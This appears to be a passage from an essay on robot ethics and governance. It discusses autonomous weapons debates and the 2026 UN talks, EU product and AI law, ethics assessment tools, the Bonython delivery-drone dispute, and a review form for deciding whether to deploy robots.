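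One reply to the dignity objection is that soldiers already kill people without acknowledging them. A gunner who fires a shell from 20 km away understands the soldier it kills no better than a robot would. Opponents can answer that the gunner or his commander chose the target for a reason and could be asked to explain it. But a commander also decides to launch an autonomous weapon, and the difference is small if he confines it to one building for ten minutes and much larger if he sends it to search a whole city for a week. This supports limits on where and how long such weapons may operate, as well as on what they may attack. Dignity gives no reason to ban a weapon that shoots down only unmanned missiles.

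Suppose that attacking a command post with soldiers would kill ten civilians, and attacking it with an autonomous weapon would kill two. Someone whose objection to the weapon is absolute has to accept eight more civilian deaths so that a human will choose the targets. People accept deaths like these to uphold some principles, including the ban on torture. But torture is wrong whoever does it, whereas killing an enemy soldier in battle is often lawful, so it is less clear why using a machine to do it should be unconditionally wrong. Tasioulas allows that the benefits of autonomous weapons might justify the sacrifice of human judgement. That seems right if there is strong evidence that the weapons save many lives, but there is currently no such evidence.

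### Responsibility

In "Killer Robots" (2007), Robert Sparrow argued that if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime, there might be nobody who could justly be held responsible. The programmer may have warned of its limits, the commander could not predict what it would do, and punishing a machine makes no sense. The title of Stanciuc (2026), *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, sums up part of this worry, but it doesn't follow that no human can be held accountable.

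A law could make a commander answerable for using a weapon outside the conditions in which the army had tested it, and require the state to compensate victims in every case. A recorder like the one proposed for care robots would help investigators find out what went wrong. These measures would work well for negligence and compensation. But if everyone had acted carefully and the weapon still attacked a school, there would be no one to blame. Calling the commander a war criminal would be unjust, since he neither intended the attack nor could have foreseen it.

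Human soldiers also cause tragedies for which nobody is guilty, and armies often fail to punish soldiers who are guilty. The objection may be that weaker accountability will lead to more unlawful killing, which is a prediction about harm. Or it may be that a victim's family deserves an answer from someone responsible, and losing that is a real loss even if fewer people die. Most people would probably accept that loss to prevent many deaths. But Tasioulas is right that a dangerous machine is hard to justify if nobody can trace why it acted as it did, because its makers then can't correct it either.

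### Easier resort to war

Noel Sharkey and other critics fear that leaders will go to war more readily if they can send machines instead of soldiers. This is a claim about harm, and it could overturn Arkin's case, since one extra war might kill far more civilians than better targeting would save.

Defenders can reply that body armour and cruise missiles also make fighting less dangerous for the side that has them, and that governments sometimes act too late to stop a massacre, for example, because they fear casualties. The objection also applies to remotely operated drones, which already keep their crews out of danger. Autonomy could also allow fighting on a much larger scale, because the number of weapons no longer depends on the number of operators.

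In principle, researchers could compare how often governments used force before and after they acquired armed drones, allowing for the threats they faced. But wars are rare and have many causes, so the result would probably be uncertain for a long time, and governments will have to decide on the rules before they have a clear answer.

### The UN talks in late 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. A group of government experts will "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and only after that will states decide whether it will be binding.

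Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to such rules, but decisions under the convention require consensus, so a single state can block them. JURIST attributes the outcome to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, while Stanciuc says Russia blocked formal negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons.

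Russia's position is easier to defend against the objection that machines might kill unlawfully than against the objection from dignity. Existing law already forbids attacks on civilians, whoever or whatever carries them out, so if the only concern is unlawful killing, better testing and enforcement might be the remedy. But a machine that followed those rules perfectly could still select whom to kill, and anyone who objects to that on grounds of dignity needs a new rule about who makes the decision.

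The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants such a rule, one that preserves "meaningful human control" over the use of force. It regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate (ICRC, 2026). Three days after the conference ended, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, repeated the demand for human control in a speech to the UN Security Council (ICRC, 2026). The experts will have to say how much control is enough, and in particular whether a commander who sets a weapon's area, duration and type of target has meaningfully chosen its victims.

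## Making the decision and reviewing it

Governments are at least discussing autonomous weapons in one forum. For most other robots, nobody has to decide whether the whole argument that their benefits justify them holds. Funders, ethics boards, firms, regulators and buyers each decide part of it, and they can all approve a robot without anyone having compared it with alternatives such as a hoist, a soft toy or an extra member of staff.

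### Who decides now

Research funders usually want to know whether a project is new, feasible and likely to have some impact. Applicants forecast that impact themselves, and funders seldom check years later whether the forecast was right.

An ethics board protects the people who take part in a study. Under US federal rules, the board should not count the long-range effects of applying the research as risks of the study. It could therefore stop a trial because a lifting robot might drop someone, but not because the robot's success might lead care homes to dismiss staff.

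A firm considers whether enough customers will pay and what an accident would cost it. Regulators mostly want to know whether the robot is safe. A care-home manager wants to know whether she can afford it and whether it works in her building. The people who will live or work around the robot usually have their say last, if at all, although they know most about whether they need it.

*A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) proposes further responsibilities for several of these groups. Its 31 authors developed it from a 2023 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. They want universities to teach engineers to study people's needs and alternative solutions, and companies to be open about what their robots cannot do. Governments would inform the public about alternatives as well as write rules.

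Even then, nobody has the job of comparing a particular robot with its alternatives before a sale. An organisation that pays on other people's behalf, such as a ministry, an insurer or a care home, is the natural candidate because it already has to choose between uses of the money.

### Rules that require a benefit and rules that limit risk

European law requires evidence of benefit for only some robots. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, sets the strictest requirements. The maker of a medical robot must show that the robot achieves its stated purpose and that its risks are acceptable when weighed against the benefit to patients. The clinical evaluation must consider the alternative treatments available, and the maker must keep collecting data after the sale. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent body checks at least some of this work.

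Most other robots are machinery. The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 with no transition period, according to Hansato's *EU Machinery Regulation 2027* (2026), a guide for importers. Makers have to identify hazards, reduce them and document what they did. Some products need an independent check, including safety components that rely on self-modifying machine learning. But a robot can meet all these requirements without being useful to anyone.

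The AI Act regulates systems by risk (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). It bans a few uses, such as most software that infers workers' emotions, largely regardless of their benefit. For "high-risk" systems, it requires measures such as risk management and human oversight.

A law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems (National Law Review). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

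Accounts differ on how the EU changed its AI rules for machinery. The National Law Review lists machinery among the products for which the EU has postponed duties. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, write that the change removed machinery from the directly applicable high-risk rules, and that the European Commission has until August 2028 to put equivalent safeguards into the Machinery Regulation. Under either account, specific duties for AI in factory and warehouse robots may not arrive until August 2028. Ståhl and Romani, who are trade unionists, describe a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of why. The driver could then struggle to show that he wasn't at fault.

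| EU law | What the maker has to show | Evidence of benefit? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | The device works for its medical purpose, and the benefit justifies the risk | Yes | In application since May 2021 |
| Machinery Regulation | The machine meets health and safety requirements | No | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The maker manages risks and provides for human oversight | No | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |

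A maker can influence which law applies by choosing what to promise. If it says that a talking robot treats depression, it needs clinical evidence. If it says that the same robot "supports wellbeing", it probably doesn't. The vaguer promise is cheaper to make and harder to test. *Who Owns the Robot?* (Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues, 2025) describes wellness applications of AI as a grey area and adds that ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, doesn't appear to cover psychological and emotional safety.

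There is a decent case for rules that only limit risk. Sellers don't have to prove that a lamp or a board game improves people's lives, and a firm with a good but unusual product might not survive if it had to spend years on trials to prove its benefits. Buyers can judge whether a robot vacuum cleaner is worth the money, and many can return it.

This defence is much weaker when the buyer and the user are different people. A resident can't return a robot that her care home bought, and a pedestrian didn't buy the delivery robot on her pavement. The purchaser or the licensing authority can demand evidence that product law doesn't require, as the German rule on self-driving cars does. A ministry could include this requirement in its tender.

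### Three tools for a project team

A team can use several tools to examine its own project. One is BS 8611, the British Standards Institution's guide to the ethical design and use of robots, published in 2016 and revised in 2023. A team following it handles ethical problems much as engineers handle physical hazards. The team lists the hazards, such as deception, loss of privacy or loss of jobs, and describes the harm each could cause. It then chooses a way to reduce each risk and a way to check that it worked.

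For a robot seal, the hazard might be that residents believe it is alive. The harm could be distress when staff take it away, or humiliation on learning the truth. Staff could reduce the risk by never describing the seal as a real animal, and the team could check whether this works by asking residents what they think the seal is. This process is useful because it turns a general worry about deception into a question the team can answer.

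A team using the BS 8611 guide may decide not to build a robot because it can't reduce a risk to an acceptable level. But the team decides what is acceptable, and using the guide is voluntary. The guide is also meant for finding harms, so a team using it would find little reason to reject a robot that has no serious hazards but also no benefit.

IEEE 7010, published in 2020 by the engineering association IEEE, comes closer to testing the benefit. It is a recommended practice for assessing how autonomous systems affect human well-being. The team first identifies the system's users and others it may affect. The team then chooses indicators from areas such as health, work, community and life satisfaction, collects data, uses the results to improve the system, and repeats the process.

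For a lifting robot, the indicators might include carers' back pain and how long residents wait to get up. The team would have to record both before the robot arrives, which many robot projects fail to do. Any later change may have other causes, as with the fall in loneliness among users of the ElliQ companion, so the team should also track the same indicators in a similar home without the robot. IEEE 7010 sets no score below which a team must stop, so a team could find that well-being had fallen and respond with another round of improvements.

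The roadmap is broader and less procedural. It sets out rights and values, including dignity, privacy, fairness and sustainability, and covers five phases of a robot's life, from design to maintenance after deployment. Makers would document the robot's goals, hardware, software and predicted behaviour. An independent organisation would then carry out seven checks, including inspecting the machine, testing it under abnormal conditions, and reviewing its code and risk assessment.

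Of the three, the roadmap has the most direct question about whether to build: "Why, where, and by whom should a robot prototype be created at all?" It makes designers accountable for the answer, but none of the seven checks covers that answer, because they concern safety, function and reliability. The roadmap also lists evaluating how effective robots are for their target population among the less urgent gaps. That seems the wrong order, since there is little point in working out how to trade a benefit against other values before knowing whether it exists.

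A newer tool, the HRI Value Compass, has the same limitation. It is a website that helps researchers see which values a planned interaction may affect. In *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) reviewed 43 publications, consulted ethics experts in two focus groups, built the website and tested it in a pilot study. A designer might learn from it that her robot could make someone dependent, but only after she has started designing the robot.

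No one seems to have published a comparison of projects that used any of these tools with similar projects that didn't, so nobody can say how often the tools change a decision. The roadmap lists indicators of progress in responsible robotics as an urgent gap. Langman, Capicotto and colleagues (2021) argue in *Roboethics principles and policies in Europe and North America* that voluntary ethical policies leave loopholes and that governments need enforceable ones.

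Funders could easily provide better evidence by publishing how many projects completed an assessment, how many changed as a result and how many stopped. If 200 teams filled in the forms and none dropped or substantially altered a robot, the assessment would probably be a formality.

### Asking people whether they want a robot

The people affected can find problems that the team missed. Axelsson and colleagues held three workshops in Cambridge, with 22 participants, on robots that coach people in mental wellbeing. Six visitors to a science festival did a short exercise with a robot and then talked to a researcher for about ten minutes. The other two groups were twelve attendees at a conference for women in computer science and four academics interested in the history and philosophy of science. They watched a video of a robot and held discussions of about 40 minutes.

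Everyone filled in a worksheet covering six topics, including physical safety, data security and emotional effects. Two researchers grouped the answers and their own notes into themes, which they phrased as four questions. These ask:

1. whether the robot is safe, and how anyone can tell
2. whom the makers designed it for, and who took part in the design
3. who owns it and the data it collects
4. why the job needs a robot at all

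When discussing ownership, participants in the academic group said that they wouldn't use such a robot if their employer could see the data. They feared that an employer might make staff "perform a type of wellness", and that the robot could become a way of silencing complaints. They seemed to trust a healthcare provider more. People could therefore welcome the robot in a clinic but resent it in an office, and a laboratory test would be unlikely to show this difference.

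The study can't show how common these views are. The groups were small and came from university events, and most participants never met a robot. The researchers followed an ethics committee's advice not to record who the festival visitors were. Axelsson and colleagues present the questions as a conversation starter rather than a checklist, but they also want makers to publish answers before a robot goes into use. They add that people should be able to refuse a wellbeing robot without losing access to support.

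The festival workshop also illustrates a common problem with consultation. Visitors could choose between QTrobot, which is 90 cm tall and looks like a child, and the smaller, toy-like Misty. Several preferred Misty because it was cute. Their preference is useful to a designer, but it doesn't show that they wanted either robot.

Suppose a care home asks 100 residents to choose between two companion robots, and 70 choose robot A. It then offers the same residents four options at equal cost: robot A, robot B, more time with staff, or no change. This time 12 choose robot A, 5 choose robot B, 63 choose more time with staff, and 20 choose no change. The first vote shows that 70% of residents prefer robot A to robot B, but that is a bad reason to buy robot A when most of them would rather have more time with staff.

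Large surveys seldom offer such a choice. In a European Commission survey of about 26,000 people, published in February 2025, over 60% had a positive view of robots and AI at work, and 84% thought they needed careful management. Langman and colleagues cite an older survey of more than 20,000 workers in the EU, most of whom agreed that robots steal people's jobs. Both results can hold because someone can like a machine that lifts boxes and still expect a colleague to lose his job to it. A warehouse manager can't learn from either survey whether her own staff want the robot she is considering.

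### A suburb that objected to delivery drones

Wing, a drone company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, ran a delivery trial in the Canberra suburb of Bonython from July 2018 to February 2019, and residents had to deal with drones that almost none of them had ordered. *Resisting technological inevitability* (Zenz and Powles, 2024) reconstructs the resulting dispute from sources that include 1,119 pages of government documents that residents obtained through freedom of information requests. The paper clearly sides with the residents, but the documents support much of its account.

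Wing let 164 "testers" in a suburb of about 4,000 people order deliveries by drone. They mostly ordered food and coffee, which arrived an average of seven minutes and 36 seconds later, according to Sparke Helmore's *The unique noise of drones*. The other residents heard the drones without being able to order from them.

Several authorities could have weighed the trial's benefits against its harms. The federal aviation regulator considered physical safety. The territory's government licensed the launch site, and before the trial its officials had listed 15 risks, including noise, privacy and harm to wildlife. The government later argued that it had little power to regulate drones, and it referred complaints to Wing. It relied on Wing's noise measurements and on an economic report that Wing had commissioned. Its ecologists thought Wing's wildlife research was not a sufficient basis for the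 trial, but the trial went ahead. The government had set no criteria for success, and an internal document recorded "no forward plan of conducting an evaluation".

Within a month of the launch, residents had formed a group, Bonython Against Drones, which collected 1,043 signatures for a petition to end the trial, more than six times the number of testers. The group said about 80% of the people it canvassed objected, whereas Wing told an inquiry that only 40% of the feedback it had received was negative. Neither figure comes from a random sample, since the canvassers were collecting signatures against the drones and Wing counted only people who contacted it. The government could have found out what share of residents objected by surveying a few hundred chosen at random.

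At the inquiry, the chair suggested to Nev Sheather, who led the group, that residents might accept drones that were quiet, safe and private. Sheather said no. He opposed having the service at all, because Wing planned so many more flights that they would cancel out any reduction in noise. If each drone became 10 decibels quieter, which people hear as roughly half as loud, ten times as many flights would return the average noise level to where it started.

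The ACT Legislative Assembly (2019) recorded 151 submissions, 26 witnesses and four recommendations, which Zenz and Powles call very modest. The residents' main achievement came from reading the law closely. They argued that existing aircraft noise rules covered drones, and the responsible federal department admitted that it had been misinterpreting the rules, then began to review them.

Canberra is a less clear case of refusal than it first appears. Wing ended the Bonython trial a few weeks before its licence expired, and Zenz and Powles take this as a sign that the suburb had won. But by April 2019 Wing was flying in the north of the city, and it stayed for more than four years. When it left in 2023, it said it now operated from shopping centres and had found no suitable one in Canberra. The protests may have contributed, though nobody outside the company can be sure.

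Wing's supporters could say that the residents were blocking a valuable service, for example to a disabled person who needs medicine quickly. That would be a good argument for flying medicine, but it does little to justify flying coffee over 4,000 people, and a licence could distinguish between the two. Supporters could also point to Logan in Queensland, where Wing made more than 50,000 deliveries in 2021 with little organised protest. Zenz and Powles reply that a lack of protest doesn't show approval, since Bonython happened to have a retired aviation lawyer and a former public servant with time to organise. Logan's residents may have approved of the deliveries or may have lacked people to organise opposition, which is another reason to ask residents directly.

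### Measures and stopping conditions

The Bonython trial could hardly fail, because nobody had said what failure would look like. A team should decide this before launch, while it has no results to defend. For a lifting robot in a care home, the conditions might be:

- The home stops at once if the robot drops or traps anybody, and restarts only after someone independent of the maker has found the cause.
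- After three months, the home returns the robot if lifts take more staff time than before, counting the time to fetch, clean and charge it.
- The home also returns it if staff use it for fewer than half of the lifts they had planned, or if residents who tried it mostly ask for a carer instead.

The three months matter because first impressions can be wrong. The PARO robot seal's early advantage over a switched-off one, for example, faded within weeks. Other machines may seem less useful at first than they turn out to be, since staff are often slow until they have learned to use them.

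A short trial can show whether a robot saves time, but it is poor at ruling out rare accidents. If a robot completes *n* lifts without dropping anyone, a care home can be 95% confident only that the true drop rate is below about 3/*n*. The same calculation applies to self-driving cars that have not had a fatal crash. After 1,000 safe lifts, the rate could still be 3 in 1,000, and a home that does 20,000 lifts a year would then average about 60 drops a year. Homes that use the same robot should pool their records, and the maker should have to report accidents to all of them.

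It also matters whether the robot detects its own errors. Araiza-Illan and colleagues compare two systems for locating a vehicle. One is right 99% of the time but never detects its errors, while the other is right only 90% of the time but detects 99% of its errors. The first gives the vehicle an undetected wrong position 1% of the time, and the second about 0.1%. However, a vehicle using the second system would have to stop or get help about a tenth of the time, which could use up much of the labour it was meant to save. A review should count both undetected errors and requests for help.

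Software updates can make an earlier review out of date. According to the roadmap, an over-the-air update can significantly change how a vehicle drives. A buyer should require notice of any change that affects the robot's movements, its sensors or the data it collects, and should then repeat the relevant tests.

The decision to stop using the robot shouldn't rest only with the manager who bought it, because she may want to prove that she was right. It should also ignore the purchase price, except for whatever the home can recover by returning or selling the robot. Suppose a robot cost $30,000, has no resale value, and needs $6,000 a year in staff time and maintenance to produce benefits worth $4,000 a year. Keeping it to justify the purchase would lose the home another $2,000 every year.

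### When the maker withdraws the robot

Sometimes a robot's maker ends its use before the owners do. Jibo, a talking home robot introduced in 2017, depended on its company's servers. Gamboa recounts that the company ran into financial trouble and the servers shut down, leaving owners with useless machines. Another company announced new funding in 2020, but she found no sign that anything had come of it.

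Moxie, a robot that cost about $800 and was meant to help children develop social and emotional skills, ended in a similar way. Its maker abruptly discontinued it and offered no refunds, and some parents presumably had to explain to their children why the robot would stop talking. The company later released software that let technically skilled owners run the robot through their own computers, but this is little use to most parents.

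Not every social robot ends like this. PARO dates from 2003 and is still in production, and Sony brought back its robot dog AIBO in 2018 after discontinuing an earlier version. But a buyer can't tell in advance which companies will last, even if they are large. Nelson (2026) reports in *Wing quietly axes Australian drone delivery operations* that Wing ended its whole Australian service in early 2026 to concentrate on growing demand in the United States. Customers who had come to rely on the drones had no more say in that decision than the residents of Bonython had in the drones' arrival.

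A withdrawal plan is easiest to negotiate before the sale, when the maker still wants the order. It should include a minimum period of support, with a partial refund if the maker ends it early. The maker can deposit the server software with a third party, who releases it if the company fails. The plan should also cover what happens to recordings from people's homes and who will recycle the machine.

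None of this helps a person who has become attached to the robot or can no longer manage without it. A care home should keep enough trained staff and ordinary equipment to take over, and should tell residents and families at the start that the robot may be withdrawn. If the home can't afford to keep a fallback, it should count the risk of sudden withdrawal among the robot's harms.

### A review form

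The form below combines these steps. The applicant fills in the middle column, and a reviewer with no stake in the project applies the last one. "Unknown" is an acceptable entry, but the more unknowns there are, the fewer people the robot should reach. The reviewer can refuse the project, allow research only, allow a limited trial with an end date, or allow ordinary use. A good answer in one row can't make up for a failure in another, because a robot that works perfectly may still be unnecessary or unfair.

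| Step | What the applicant writes | Send it back if |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Whom the robot will help, with what and by how much, and how they said that they need it | The need exists only if somebody builds the robot |
| Alternatives | What the same money would achieve through staff, a simpler device, or the same machine under a person's control | The only comparison is with doing nothing |
| Forecast | The chance that the robot will work and that people will keep using it, with reasons | The main evidence is a demonstration, with no count of how often a person stepped in |
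| Results | What trials measured, against what, and for how long | The trial ended before the novelty could wear off |
| Side effects | Effects on jobs, pay, staff time, bystanders, energy and waste | The same saving appears twice |
| Fairness | Who gains, who bears the risk, and who will compensate the losers | Compensation depends on a promise, with no contract, fund or law behind it |
| Wrongs | Any deception, surveillance or loss of human contact, and why it is acceptable | The only answer is that the benefit is large |
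| Consent | Whom the applicant asked, and how a person can refuse | "No robot" was not an option, or refusing means losing a service |
| Law | Which safety rules apply, and what they leave out | The applicant treats legal approval as proof of benefit |
| Review | Measures, dates, stopping conditions, and who can stop the robot | No result would lead anyone to stop |
| Withdrawal | Who will support the robot, for how long, and what will replace it | Users would be left with nothing if the maker closed |
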